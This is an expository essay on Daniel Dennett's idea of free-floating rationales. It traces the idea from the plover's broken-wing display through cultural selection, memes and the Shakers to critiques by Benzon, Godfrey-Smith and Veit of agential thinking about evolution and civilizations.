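# Free-floating rationales and the purposes ascribed to cultural evolution and civilizations

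## Three kinds of reason, and how selection produces things that look designed

A free-floating rationale is a reason that explains why something exists, even though nobody ever had that reason in mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) first used the term for the traits of plants and animals. He later extended it to human culture, including words, rituals, institutions and tools that work well for reasons their users may never have thought of. Other writers go further and claim that technology, capital or civilization as a whole wants something. People who argue about such claims tend to use the same few words ("reason", "purpose", "function", "value") to mean different things.

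A standard example is the plover, a small shorebird that lays its eggs on open ground. When a fox comes near the nest, the parent may move off to one side and flutter along the sand as though it had a broken wing. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes how the bird spreads and drags a wing or its tail as it moves slowly away from the nest, and may call or flash brightly colored feathers. The fox follows what looks like an easy meal. Once it is far enough from the eggs, the plover flies away.

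The display protects the eggs, and it seems natural to say that this is the reason for it. The plover might have this reason, though the fox certainly does not. In Dennett's view, a reason of this kind need not belong to anyone.

### Explaining, moving and favoring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason for an action. An explanatory reason explains why the action took place. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. A normative reason counts in favor of the action.

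The entry's example is Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but his belief in it explains the killing. Nothing counts in favor of the killing, since Desdemona is faithful and infidelity would not justify murder anyway. In other cases, one consideration can be more than one kind of reason. A finance minister may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to tax them. If a corrupt minister introduces the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it does not motivate her.

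These definitions concern actions, whereas a free-floating rationale usually concerns a trait or a practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions a wider usage, which covers anything that features in the explanation of anything. In that sense, whatever explains why a wing or a taboo exists is an explanatory reason for it.

Biologists have looked for the explanatory reason for the broken-wing display by comparing species. De Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022), in *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, found records of it in 285 species from 52 families, scattered so widely over the bird family tree that it probably evolved several times. They matched these species with close relatives not known to perform the display, and tested 16 possible influences. Latitude had the strongest effect. Their model estimated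 that the display is performed by 33.6% of species whose range stays within 30 degrees of the equator, and by 59.6% of those whose range extends to between 50 and 80 degrees. A likely cause is that nest predators in temperate regions hunt more by day, and the display can only fool a predator that sees it. Birds with exposed nests also displayed more often than birds with hidden ones. The team expected more displays in open country but found slightly fewer. The claim that the display exists because it draws predators away is therefore an ordinary causal hypothesis, and the evidence for or against it does not concern what a plover thinks.

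What motivates the plover is a separate question. To investigate it, Carolyn Ristau, who studies animal minds in the field, sent human intruders toward the nests and chicks of piping plovers. The philosopher Veit summarizes her results in *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*. The birds changed position before displaying, and in all 13 cases in which a bird flew to its new position, it flew closer to the intruder. When the intruder did not follow, the bird stopped and came back toward the intruder in over half of the cases, and in almost a third it displayed more intensely. When the intruder followed, the bird never came back. Ristau concludes that the plover wants to lead the intruder away from its young, and Veit agrees, although many scientists still regard the display as a fixed, innate response. The samples are small and the intruders were people, not foxes, but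 a reflex would not easily explain such flexible behavior. The flexibility is much weaker evidence that the plover has any idea why the trick works, i.e. that the intruder thinks the bird is injured.

The third kind of reason, the normative kind, is always a reason for someone. The fact that the display draws the fox away may count in favor of displaying for the plover, but not for the fox, which has cubs to feed. The comparison of 285 species contains no information about whose side to take.

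Much of the later dispute over free-floating rationales is about arguments that shift from the explanatory sense of "reason" to the normative one. Suppose a village forbids a certain mushroom, and the ban has lasted because families who ignored it fell ill. This history explains the ban and also gives the villagers a reason to keep it, provided the mushroom is still poisonous and they would rather not be ill. Now suppose a clan practices revenge killing, and the custom has lasted because clans without it lost their land to bolder neighbors. This explanation has the same form and may be just as well supported, but a member of the clan could accept it and still want the killing to stop.

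The fact that a practice outlasted its rivals is not by itself a reason to follow it on two of the main philosophical accounts of normative reasons. On desire-based accounts, a fact is a reason for a person to do something if it helps explain how doing it would achieve what that person desires. On value-based accounts, the fact has to help explain how the act would achieve something good. Other philosophers hold that the idea of a reason is too basic to analyze, which leaves open the possibility that survival counts in a practice's favor, though anyone who thinks it does would still have to argue for that.

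### The conditions for selection

The plover's display looks designed, but no designer was involved. Parents whose fluttering happened to distract predators raised more chicks, the chicks inherited the tendency, and later variations built on the ones that had already worked. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) compares several textbook versions of this idea and summarizes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation in its members' characteristics that is inherited and causes different rates of reproduction.

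The rate at which organisms reproduce matters as well as the number of offspring they leave. Suppose two types of organism reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference between the types. Godfrey-Smith compares their growth by solving the equation 1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x), summed over ages x in days, for λ, the factor by which a type multiplies per day. In the equation, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. The answer is 2 for type A and √2, or about 1.41, for type B. Starting from one individual each, ten days yield 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. The same arithmetic would apply to songs. A song that listeners teach to others within a day will come to far outnumber one that they teach within a month, even if every listener teaches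 the same number of people.

The word "causes" also matters, because a trait can spread by accident, as height does if tall plants leave more seedlings only because a landslide happened to bury the short ones. A trait can also spread because it accompanies another trait that succeeds. An empire might conquer its neighbors because it has better steel, and bring its custom of fasting in spring with it. An observer could easily invent a benefit to explain why the fasting spread, but the fasting did nothing to cause its own spread. The fact that a trait has spread is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the trait has a rationale.

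Inheritance requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation, so offspring need not be faithful copies.

None of these conditions refers to genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes the scheme as substrate-neutral, meaning that it applies wherever things in one generation give rise to similar things in the next. Charles Darwin had already applied it to words, and said that the survival of favored words "is natural selection". The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* gives an example. Some English speakers say "chid" for the past tense of "chide" and others say "chided" (variation). People pick up the form they hear (inheritance). If "chided" is easier to remember, it will spread as more people use it and pass it on. This is cultural selection, in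 which some practices, ideas or tools spread and last because of their effects while others die out. Whether a given part of culture meets the conditions is a matter of fact. Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, stresses that if variation, competition or inheritance is missing, evolution does not happen.

Tools fit the pattern of selection fairly well. Makers tinker with them, apprentices copy their teachers, and the types that suit local needs become more common. Recipes also vary and pass from cook to cook, but a home cook may learn a hundred and go on making only ten. Those ten last in that kitchen without being copied there, and some researchers have built models in which this kind of persistence counts alongside copying.

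Rituals differ from village to village, and children learn them by taking part. A ritual may spread because the groups that practice it grow or attract converts, or because people find it easy to remember and repeat, whether or not it benefits them. Firms differ in their routines, which spread when rivals imitate the successful ones and when employees leave to start companies. When a recession merely bankrupts the weaker firms, no routines are copied. In the biological equivalent, which Godfrey-Smith calls culling, some individuals die and the mix of types shifts, but none reproduce. He does not count culling alone as evolution by natural selection. A shakeout can raise the average quality of the remaining firms, but without imitators or spin-offs it cannot build one improvement on another.

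Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, cited in the encyclopedia's entry on cultural evolution, reject the whole comparison. They argue that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or selection, and that the comparison leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain cultural change. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens takes a middle position, treating cultural selection as one factor among several and pointing out that Darwin used it sparingly. In Darwin's account of morality, selection among individuals and then among tribes explains the early growth of sympathy. Later moral development comes from language, shared experience and reasoning, as people work out better rules and explain them to each other. So a practice that looks well designed may have been designed by people who knew what they were doing, in which case its rationale was not free-floating.

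A whole civilization is the hardest case. Darwin thought that tribes could compete and that the more cooperative ones would win, and something similar may be true of ancient empires, which had rivals and left successors that took over their laws and scripts. A single worldwide civilization has no rivals to differ from and no offspring to inherit its traits. Some textbook definitions are looser than Godfrey-Smith's and count differences in survival as differences in fitness, but such differences still require at least two civilizations. Even if a worldwide civilization lasted a very long time, that would not show that selection had shaped it as a whole, although selection could act on the firms, rituals and tools inside it.

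### The intentional stance, function and value

People still find it useful to talk about evolved things as though they had aims, and Dennett explains this with the intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and expects it to act on them. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory predict its next move from the electrical state of its chips or from its program. In practice, the player assumes that the computer wants to win and can see the board, and so expects it to take an undefended queen. This prediction is usually right, whether or not the computer has anything like a human desire. Dennett's 1983 article *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* recommended the method to people who study animal behavior, using vervet monkeys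 as the example. Ristau's hypothesis about what plovers want is an application of it.

The selected function of a trait is the effect that made earlier versions of the trait spread. The heart's selected function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A value is something that a person considers worth pursuing or protecting, and treats as a reason when deciding what to do. Unlike a selected function, a value requires a mind that holds it. In work on artificial intelligence, alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

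Any claim that an evolved thing has a purpose, whether the thing is a wing, a taboo or an economy, raises four questions:

1. What is under selection? There has to be a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. For the broken-wing display it is plovers, or the genes they carry.
2. Who benefits? The beneficiary is whatever gains from the trait in the way that explains its spread. It may be a person or a group. It may also be a meme, a unit of culture that people copy from one another and that can do well as a copy while doing its carriers no good.
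3. Does anyone represent the reason? A plover may want the fox gone without grasping why a dragging wing achieves this. People may follow a custom with no idea of its effects, with a mistaken idea, or with a correct one.
4. Does anyone endorse the result? Endorsement is a person's continued approval of a value after learning where it came from and what it does. A clan member who learns why revenge killing lasted may go on approving of it or may not, and the history does not settle which.

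## Dennett's view that there are reasons nobody has

Dennett introduced free-floating rationales in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, a 1983 article which recommended the intentional stance to people who study animals. An observer who takes this stance treats an animal as a rational agent, and so may credit a bird with reasoning that no bird can do. Dennett illustrated the problem with the broken-wing display. He borrowed a device from the biologist Richard Dawkins and wrote the speech that a bird would have to make to itself if it fully understood its own trick. *In Search of Dennett’s Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon 2015) quotes the speech. The bird would have to know that it cannot protect its chicks once the predator finds them, that the predator will soon do so, that the predator would also like to eat the parent but will only try if it sees a reasonable chance, and that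 a bird that seems unable to fly looks like a reasonable chance. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird thinks like this, and suggested that, more realistically, the bird sees a predator and feels a tremendous urge to do a silly dance.

Suppose the bird has only the urge. The speech is then false as an account of the bird's thoughts, but it still explains why the urge arises when a predator approaches and not when the bird is alone. Dennett therefore kept the rationale but ascribed it to the evolving genotype, the inherited design that selection has shaped over many generations, rather than to the bird. His answer to who had recognized the trick's value, if no bird ever did, was Mother Nature, "that is to say: nobody". Ristau's experiments suggest that plovers have rather more than an urge, but this does not affect Dennett's argument as long as some part of the rationale is beyond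 the bird's understanding.

He also said that for such a rationale to exist, there must be cases in which it predicts something. Some moths have spots on their wings that look like eyes, though no moth designed them. If the spots exist because they deceive predators, moths hunted by bats rather than birds should lack them, since bats hunt by sound. Finding eyespots on many moths hunted by bats would count against the rationale.

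The article's subtitle, *The "Panglossian paradigm" defended*, refers to a dispute about this way of explaining traits. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had compared biologists who look for a purpose in every trait to Dr. Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything is for the best. Dennett agreed that careless biologists make this mistake but did not think it discredited the method. He compared Gould and Lewontin's arguments to those of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who opposed explaining behavior by what goes on in the mind.

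### Reasons before reasoners

In 1983 Dennett assumed that evolved traits have reasons. He later tried to explain how reasons came to exist. In "The Evolution of Reasons", a 2014 essay from which Benzon also quotes, he separates two questions people ask with "why". "How come?" asks what process produced a thing, and "what for?" asks what the thing is good for. On a lifeless planet, only the first question has answers. Dennett's 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, describes how the second question came to have answers too.

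Dennett starts from the observation that some things last longer than others. *Mental Evolution* (Rathkopf, 2017), a review of the book, describes his example of patterned ground. In some cold places, stones lie in rings and other regular shapes, as though someone had arranged them. Ice forms between the dirt and the stones, and as it melts it releases some materials faster than others. If the ground is not quite level, many cycles of freezing and thawing will sort the stones. This answers the question "how come?", and there is nothing more to ask. A ring of stones may last for centuries, but it leaves no copies of itself, and its shape is not good for anything.

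Once some molecules start to copy themselves and natural selection begins, designs can be better or worse. A cell membrane that leaks is worse than one that doesn't, because cells with leaky membranes leave fewer descendants, whereas nothing makes one stone ring worse than another. There is also a reason why membranes are tight, and that reason existed for billions of years before any biologist thought of it.

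In the 2014 essay, Dennett compares free-floating rationales to numbers and centers of gravity. The sun had a certain number of planets before anyone could count them, and asteroids had centers of gravity before there were physicists. A claim about where an asteroid's center of gravity lies can be true or false and helps to predict how the asteroid will tumble, even though the center is not a part that someone could dig out. Dennett thinks free-floating rationales are no more mysterious than numbers or centers of gravity. Benzon objects that they are only ideas in the observer's mind that match a pattern in the world.

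Dennett calls natural selection an automatic reason finder that "discovers" and "endorses" reasons. He puts the verbs in quotation marks because selection has no mind and no reasons of its own. As Rathkopf explains, Dennett holds that a reason can exist without anyone representing it, just as a fact can be true before anyone knows it. This is his answer to anyone who suspects him of using "reason" in one sense for people and another for membranes. Rathkopf considers it more a recommendation about how to talk than the conclusion of an argument. That seems right, and the recommendation is harmless as long as "better design" means only better at leaving descendants. The eggs of a parasitic wasp are well designed in this sense, even though they harm the caterpillar.

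### Competence without comprehension

Dennett often compared a termite castle with the surprisingly similar-looking Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona designed by Antoni Gaudí. In an interview in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he describes the church as a top-down design by a charismatic boss who thought it out in advance. The termites have no boss and no plan. Each one responds to what is near it, and the castle is the result. There are reasons for the shape of both buildings, but only Gaudí could state his reasons, think about them and improve on them.

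Dennett calls the termites' condition "competence without comprehension". Competence is the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food, attracting a mate or solving an equation, while comprehension is understanding the principles that explain why something works. Experiments often show that a competent animal lacks comprehension, though people tend to assume that it must have both. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that a gull chick, which seems clever when it begs its mother for food, begs just as eagerly from anything with roughly the size and shape of her beak.

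Dennett credits Charles Darwin with showing that design does not require a designer who understands it, and the mathematician Alan Turing with showing that calculation does not require an understanding of arithmetic. When Turing began his work, "computers" were people who did sums for a living, and they had to understand arithmetic. A machine made of simple switches can do the same sums without error and without understanding anything. *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), Dennett's own summary of his book, extends the point to bacteria, strangler figs, cuckoo chicks and people, who find certain things disgusting, usually for good reasons that scientists are only now discovering.

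Dennett wants to explain Gaudí's understanding without putting a smaller architect inside Gaudí's head. In a 2013 talk, *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, he points out that a brain contains about 100 billion neurons, each dumber than a termite. If a mind can consist of such parts, then comprehension must come from many competences that lack it, organized in the right way. Dennett thinks the human brain can do things that a termite colony cannot because culture reorganized it, and that for most of the time people had no idea this was happening.

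### Who benefits from a custom

In *The Evolution of Culture*, Dennett (1999) writes that historians and anthropologists usually treat culture as a stock of goods. On this view, people keep their ways of building houses and lighting fires because they value them, and they trade recipes and wagons much as they trade anything else. Coca-Cola bottles spread around the world because more and more people prefer to buy a Coke. If advertising has fooled the buyers, the historian can look for the relevant desires among the advertisers. Dennett accepts that this approach explains a great deal, but he objects that it starts from people who already know what they want and considers only benefits to people.

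Dennett prefers to begin with an old lawyers' question, *cui bono?*, or who benefits? His example is an ant that climbs a stalk of grass, falls off and climbs again because a small parasite, the lancet fluke, has invaded its brain. The fluke has to get into the gut of a sheep or a cow to reproduce, and an ant at the top of a grass stalk is more likely to end up there. The climbing therefore has a good rationale, but it concerns the fluke's reproduction rather than the ant's welfare. In a note to an earlier draft, *Memes* (1998), he adds that the fluke that steers the ant dies in the process, and that its near-clones elsewhere in the ant's body go on to reproduce.

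Following Dawkins, Dennett thinks that some customs and ideas resemble the fluke. On this view, the spread of a meme ultimately benefits the meme itself, but only in the sense that it gets copied more, since a meme has no welfare. Dennett insists that this is a point of view, not a factual claim about why any particular custom spread. Someone who adopts it may still conclude that a certain fishhook spread because fishermen saw that it caught more fish.

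Biologists divide the organisms that live in or on others into three groups, and Dennett expects memes to fall into the same ones. A parasite lowers its host's fitness, or reproductive success, a commensal doesn't affect it, and a mutualist raises it. A better fishhook is a mutualist if it feeds more children who grow up to have children. A slight change in the pronunciation of a vowel is probably a commensal. Farming is hard to place, since it fed more people but may have left them worse off in the long run. The boundaries between the groups are gradual, and no practical test can show exactly where help turns into harm.

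It follows that a custom may spread among people who see no benefit in it, whether they have not noticed it, do not care about it, or firmly oppose it. Dennett illustrates this with an invented story about the origin of music. One of our distant ancestors sits on a log and happens to bang on it with a stick. The sound is slightly more pleasant than silence, so he continues. Others copy him simply because they tend to imitate, and soon the whole band is drumming. If the noise scares away game, quieter kinds of drumming will tend to replace it, other things being equal, because they leave more healthy people to pick up the habit. Dennett calls this a just-so story. It shows that a useless habit could spread by imitation, but it is not evidence that music began that way.

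The sweet tooth is a real and more complicated case. Human beings inherit a liking for sweet things, which presumably helped their ancestors to choose nourishing food. The liking has a free-floating rationale that most people who have it never think of. Sugar plantations, trade routes and dessert recipes have since spread because of this liking, whether or not the old rationale still holds. Dennett thinks the effect on people's genetic fitness has probably been negative, though he gives no figures.

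The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that "the genes hold culture on a leash" and that, although the leash is long, values would inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. Dennett replied that genes are more like a launching pad, from which people can get almost anywhere. He imagines a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook. The cookbook inspires her to join a cooking course, which is so badly organized that she starts a student protest. When the protest succeeds, she is asked to lead a movement for educational reform, and she decides she needs a law degree. Each new goal depends on one she already had, but by the end her genes explain very little about what she is trying to do.

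Dennett and Wilson disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Dennett grants that some ways of life would eventually drive anyone who adopted them extinct, so Wilson's constraint exists. He denies that it acts quickly enough to stop people from adopting them, since customs can spread in decades while genes change over thousands of years. His main support for the stronger claim that culture can reach any imaginable set of values is that nobody has shown him an obstacle. Even if he is right, some values may be much easier to reach than others.

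### A practice that spreads while lowering its carriers' birth rate

A small calculation shows how a practice can do well while its carriers' families do badly. Suppose the people who follow it leave 0.9 children each, while everyone else leaves 1.0, so that the rest of the population exactly replaces itself. All children copy their parents. Each carrier also converts 0.2 outsiders per generation, i.e. there is one convert for every five carriers. If there are C carriers now, the next generation will contain

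0.9C + 0.2C = 1.1C.

While the practice is rare and outsiders are plentiful, it grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, so 100 carriers become about 670 after twenty generations (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). Without converts, they would dwindle to about 12. The practice does not help families raise children, though an observer who saw only the growth might look for some way in which it does.

More generally, if carriers leave b children each and win c converts each, a rare practice grows whenever b + c is greater than 1. In *Dangerous memes*, a 2002 talk, Dennett discusses the Shakers, an American sect whose b was close to zero because it required celibacy of all its members. He denies that this is why they died out. As long as widows and orphans had few other places to go, the Shakers had a steady supply of new members and could in principle have gone on forever. To do so, they needed at least one convert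 per member per generation, which is much harder to achieve than 0.2.

The figure of 1.1 holds only while the practice is rare. Suppose carriers approach people at random, and a fraction p of the population already follows the practice. Each carrier then wins 0.2(1 − p) converts, so the number of carriers is multiplied by 1.1 − 0.2p each generation. The outsiders lose people to conversion, so their number is multiplied by 1 − 0.2p. The first factor is larger by 0.1 whatever the value of p, so the practice's share of the population keeps rising until everyone follows it. Then nobody is left to convert, and the whole population shrinks by a tenth every generation. This is the kind of dead end Dennett had in mind in his reply to Wilson.

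The result depends on the assumptions. If one carrier in ten gave up the practice in each generation, the initial growth would stop. Real children often reject what their parents do, and a practice that visibly empties the villages may provoke resistance. The calculation also doesn't show whether the carriers are better or worse off. The practice could be a harmful cult or a long education that people are glad to have had. Dennett would call both of them parasites by the standard of genetic fitness.

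### How people take over the reasons

Dennett also uses standards other than genetic fitness. In *Memes* he points out that people acquire new tastes, and even a taste for acquiring tastes, as when someone decides to travel or to become a collector. Once they have such interests, one can ask whether another meme serves or exploits them. People will disagree about the answer, as when one person sees scholarship and another sees an addiction to trash.

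Dennett thinks the most important effect of memes was to turn our ancestors into a new kind of thing, persons. He compares this to an event over a billion years ago, when simple cells took in some of their neighbors and the combination turned out to be more capable than either had been alone. Complex cells, and eventually all plants and animals, descend from that combination. Persons have projects, so a practice can now last because it serves someone's project, even if it does nothing for that person's genes. In Dennett's view, memes are also part of what a person is, since the outlook from which people judge a new idea consists largely of ideas they picked up earlier.

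Dennett borrows a sequence from Darwin to explain how blind copying could lead to deliberate design. A breeder who tries to produce a new kind of pigeon practices methodical selection. A man who breeds from his best dogs without intending to alter the breed practices unconscious selection. In natural selection nobody chooses anything. Dennett adds genetic engineering, which relies less on existing variation. He finds the same range in culture. The drumming habit spreads without anyone choosing it. When the drummers begin to hum, and some hums catch on better than others, listeners are selecting tunes without meaning to. Arithmetic and writing last because teachers take care to pass them on, much as farmers look after their cattle.

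Dennett thinks natural selection continues even when people act with foresight. In his view, a dachshund's short legs are as much a product of natural selection as an eagle's wings, except that the dachshund's environment included people who wanted short legs. *Memes* applies this to the Cree of northern Canada, who adopted snowmobiles. The anthropologists James Boone and Eric Alden Smith had argued that even if the idea of the snowmobile had spread better than the idea of the snowshoe, this would not be natural selection, because it would involve people making sensible decisions. Dennett replies that it would involve sensible decisions and also be natural selection. Horses multiplied among Native Americans after Europeans introduced them, and became scarcer after the car arrived. Human decisions caused both changes, yet no biologist would say that the horses' genes were no longer subject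 to selection.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that the ingenuity of cultural products comes from the minds that invent them, so selection among copies explains little. Dennett again replies that breeders have minds too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that design and selection exclude each other, but a weaker one to Pinker, who wants to know which explains more. When an engineer has worked out a solution in advance, a historian will learn more from the engineer's notes than from counting the copies.

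Dennett came to agree that the balance has shifted over time. In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change* he says that culture began as a very Darwinian process and has become less so. He uses a cube, taken from Godfrey-Smith, to show how much people understand, how far they search at random, and whether order arises locally or comes from the top. The first words, which nobody invented or deliberately adopted for their usefulness, are in one corner. Turing's computer is in the opposite corner, since nobody would have paid for it without drawings and a proof that it could work. Dennett also puts Picasso there, but only to make fun of him, answering "Baloney" to his boast that he did not search but found.

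Most cases fall between the extremes, and Rathkopf offers two examples. A crack in a glass slide helped the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discover brain cells that respond to lines. They understood very well what they were doing, but they were also lucky. A company that uses machine learning to look for new uses of cancer drugs relies much less on luck, but if a drug turns out to prevent dementia, the company may have no idea why.

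During this change, some free-floating rationales become people's own reasons. Disgust at rotten meat protected people from infection long before anyone knew about bacteria. A cook who knows about them can throw the meat away because it would make her guests ill. The old rationale is now also her reason, so she can do things that disgust alone would not lead her to do, such as boil water that looks clean or serve a cheese that smells terrible but is safe to eat.

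Dennett thinks that people understand much less of their own well-designed behavior than they suppose. He thinks they are all the time like a chess player who makes a lucky move, sees a moment later how clever it was, and lets everyone believe that he planned it. So even when someone can give a good reason for a custom, that reason may have played no part in establishing it, and may not be what keeps it going.

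Other researchers doubt that culture is becoming less Darwinian, and Dennett records two of their objections in *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, his report on a 2014 workshop he organized in Santa Fe. The psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that technology has made copying more accurate and that automated search is taking over from human designers. Peter Richerson, who models cultural evolution mathematically, called Silicon Valley a Darwinian pressure cooker in which firms recombine old designs and ruthless market competition determines which succeed. Dennett answered that engineers try only a narrow range of options and that discerning judges test the results, which makes the process more like pigeon breeding than natural selection. Nobody at the workshop could measure which trend was stronger, and Dennett described civilization as a volatile mix of the two.

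By 2017 Dennett had moved some way toward Blackmore. According to Rathkopf, the last chapter of his 2017 book describes parts of culture as becoming more Darwinian again, because machine learning and similar methods produce designs that work for reasons their makers cannot state. Dennett feared that people might no longer be able to understand what they had made, not that AI would run out of control. They would then be like the bacterium, which benefits from excellent engineering without understanding any of it. He thought there were good reasons to keep trying to understand, and he pointed out that people can state, assess and act on these reasons.

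### What he says about a culture as a whole

Dennett makes large claims about culture, and The New York Review of Books notes in its review of his 2017 book that he presents much of it as conjecture. But he does not say that a culture as a whole has a purpose. *The Evolution of Culture* treats a culture as an inventory of languages, ceremonies, tools, myths and so on, and at first takes its evolution to mean only that the inventory changes. The rationales belong to items in the inventory, and their beneficiaries differ. A fishhook may serve a family, while a catchy rumor may serve only its own spread. Each meme has to succeed in an environment made up largely of other memes. Dennett's account does not combine these separate rationales into a goal for the whole culture.

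Dennett does say that people benefit from their institutions more than they create them, and that many institutions owe their quality to a long history of trial and error. The participants in the Santa Fe workshop agreed with him about the trial and error. They also agreed that customs that lower fitness are to be expected and can persist for a variety of reasons, so a custom may not deserve trust just because it has lasted. In *Dangerous memes* Dennett says that the study of memes is morally neutral and cannot show which ones are good. He compares it to the study of HIV, where a scientist may hate the virus but has to find out how it spreads before anyone can decide what to do about it. He adds that nobody will ever get rid of all germs or all harmful ideas, and that encouraging the milder strains is more realistic.

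Dennett comes closest to treating a group as an agent in his remarks about termites. An observer can treat a whole colony as a sort of cognitive agent because it does many things that look intelligent, although most people would deny that there is anything it is like to be a termite colony. The intentional stance does not rule out treating a civilization the same way. But by the standard Dennett set in 1983, someone who did so would have to predict something about the civilization's behavior, just as the rationale for eyespots can be used to predict which moths will have them.

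## The view that selection has no reasons and civilizations have no aims

By Dennett's own standard, a rationale has to help us predict something. Bill Benzon, who writes about cognition and culture, thinks free-floating rationales don't, and in *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015) he calls them redundant. A biologist who has described what the plover does, what the fox does and how many chicks survive has described the whole pattern, and calling it a rationale does not make anything easier to predict. Dennett had said that Mother Nature, meaning nobody, recognized the value of the plover's trick. Benzon answers that there was nothing to recognize except the pattern.

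Dennett praised Dawkins for repeatedly restating his talk of selfishness in plain terms in *The Selfish Gene*. Benzon sees nothing left to restate with free-floating rationales, because the ordinary evolutionary account is already the plain version. The philosopher Samir Okasha gives an example of such a restatement in Carroll's podcast interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*. People say that trees grow tall to get more sunlight. Spelled out, this means that trees slightly taller than their neighbors had an advantage, and that the effects of selection added up over many rounds.

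Benzon argues that biologists find rationales useful, even if they are redundant, because people reuse mental equipment that evolved for something else. Ancient orators memorized speeches by imagining a walk through a temple and leaving one point of the speech at each stop. Irving Geis, an artist who drew large biological molecules, imagined walking around inside them, which let him use his sense of direction even though a molecule is not a building. Similarly, a biologist who imagines a scheming bird is using skills that people normally use on each other. Benzon cites experiments in which a logic problem that many people find hard became manageable once psychologists presented it as a problem about relationships between people. On this view, the usefulness of describing birds this way is evidence about human brains rather than birds.

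The strength of the objection depends on what counts as the pattern. If the pattern is a list of the displays seen so far, a rationale adds a good deal, because Dennett's prediction that moths hunted by bats will lack eyespots goes beyond any such list. If the pattern includes the costs and benefits that account for the displays, the prediction follows from it, but the pattern then contains the rationale under another name. Benzon asks for an explanation based on costs and benefits. He points out that astronomers could predict the motions of the planets before Newton explained them, and he wants biologists to explain the display as well as predict it. Dennett could agree to all of this. In *In Search of Dennett’s Free-Floating Rationales*, Benzon is willing to say that birds deceive, provided the word has a technical sense that does not require intention.

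The objection is stronger against talk about culture. People who mention the rationale of the broken-wing display can usually give the evolutionary account behind it, but those who mention the rationale of a wedding custom are often using the word in place of an account that nobody has given. Benzon makes this complaint about memes, which he thinks Dennett explains only by comparing them to things like computer viruses and apps.

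Other sceptics reject purposes altogether, not just a word. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, contrasts Dennett with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who holds that physics rules out purposes everywhere, including in human thought. Both think that Darwin did away with the old idea of purpose, but Dennett wants to rebuild it while Rosenberg wants to do without it. If Rosenberg is right, neither civilizations nor the people in them have aims. His argument therefore doesn't support the view, held by most sceptics about the aims of civilizations, that people have aims and civilizations do not.

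### Darwinian paranoia

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith warns against what he calls agential thinking, in which biologists describe evolution as a contest between things that have goals, agendas and strategies. He thinks it helps in some contexts but is something of a trap, because people who start to think this way find it hard to stop, even if they mean it as a metaphor. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from the biologist Richard Francis for the tendency to see reasons and plots behind every evolutionary outcome. Once people have enjoyed a grand rationale, they are reluctant to settle for a list of causes, and if one agenda doesn't fit the facts, they look for another.

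There is good evidence that people see agents too easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and out of a box. The viewers attributed goals and intentions to the shapes.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks that agential thinking distorts the theory of evolution itself. Evolution only requires each generation to resemble the one before, and nothing has to last. But an agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, at least in the form of copies. This makes genes look like the real agents, because they are copied so faithfully. It is easy to make the same mistake about culture by thinking of a bread recipe as one thing that has been trying to survive since the Middle Ages. There may only have been a long series of bakers, each of whom made something similar to what the last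 one made.

In a 2011 review, Dennett praised the book but called the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" a brilliant stroke of propaganda. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" but found no cases in which agential thinking had led biologists into a futile search or kept them from seeing a simpler truth.

Veit tries to supply such examples. His main one is *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium whose cells normally float separately in broth. Some mutants produce a glue that keeps daughter cells attached to their parents. Groups of these cells can cling to the beaker wall and form a mat across the surface, where they get more oxygen. New mutants then arise that benefit from the oxygen but make no glue. Biologists called them cheats, and as they multiply, the mat collapses. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats might help a group, contrary to the natural assumption that it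 would do better without them, because cells that can leave a doomed mat might serve as seeds for new mats. Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment that began with 140 beakers. In 2014 they reported that groups achieved higher fitness with a life cycle that used cheats than with one that purged them.

Veit's second example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into a fruiting body when starving, so that some can survive as spores. One strain depended on others to make viable spores. In the laboratory, this cheat brought down the cooperating population, but it later mutated into a new type that could thrive alone. The biologist Corina Tarnita concludes that "producers" and "non-producers" would be better terms, since they do not suggest in advance that one of the two is a problem.

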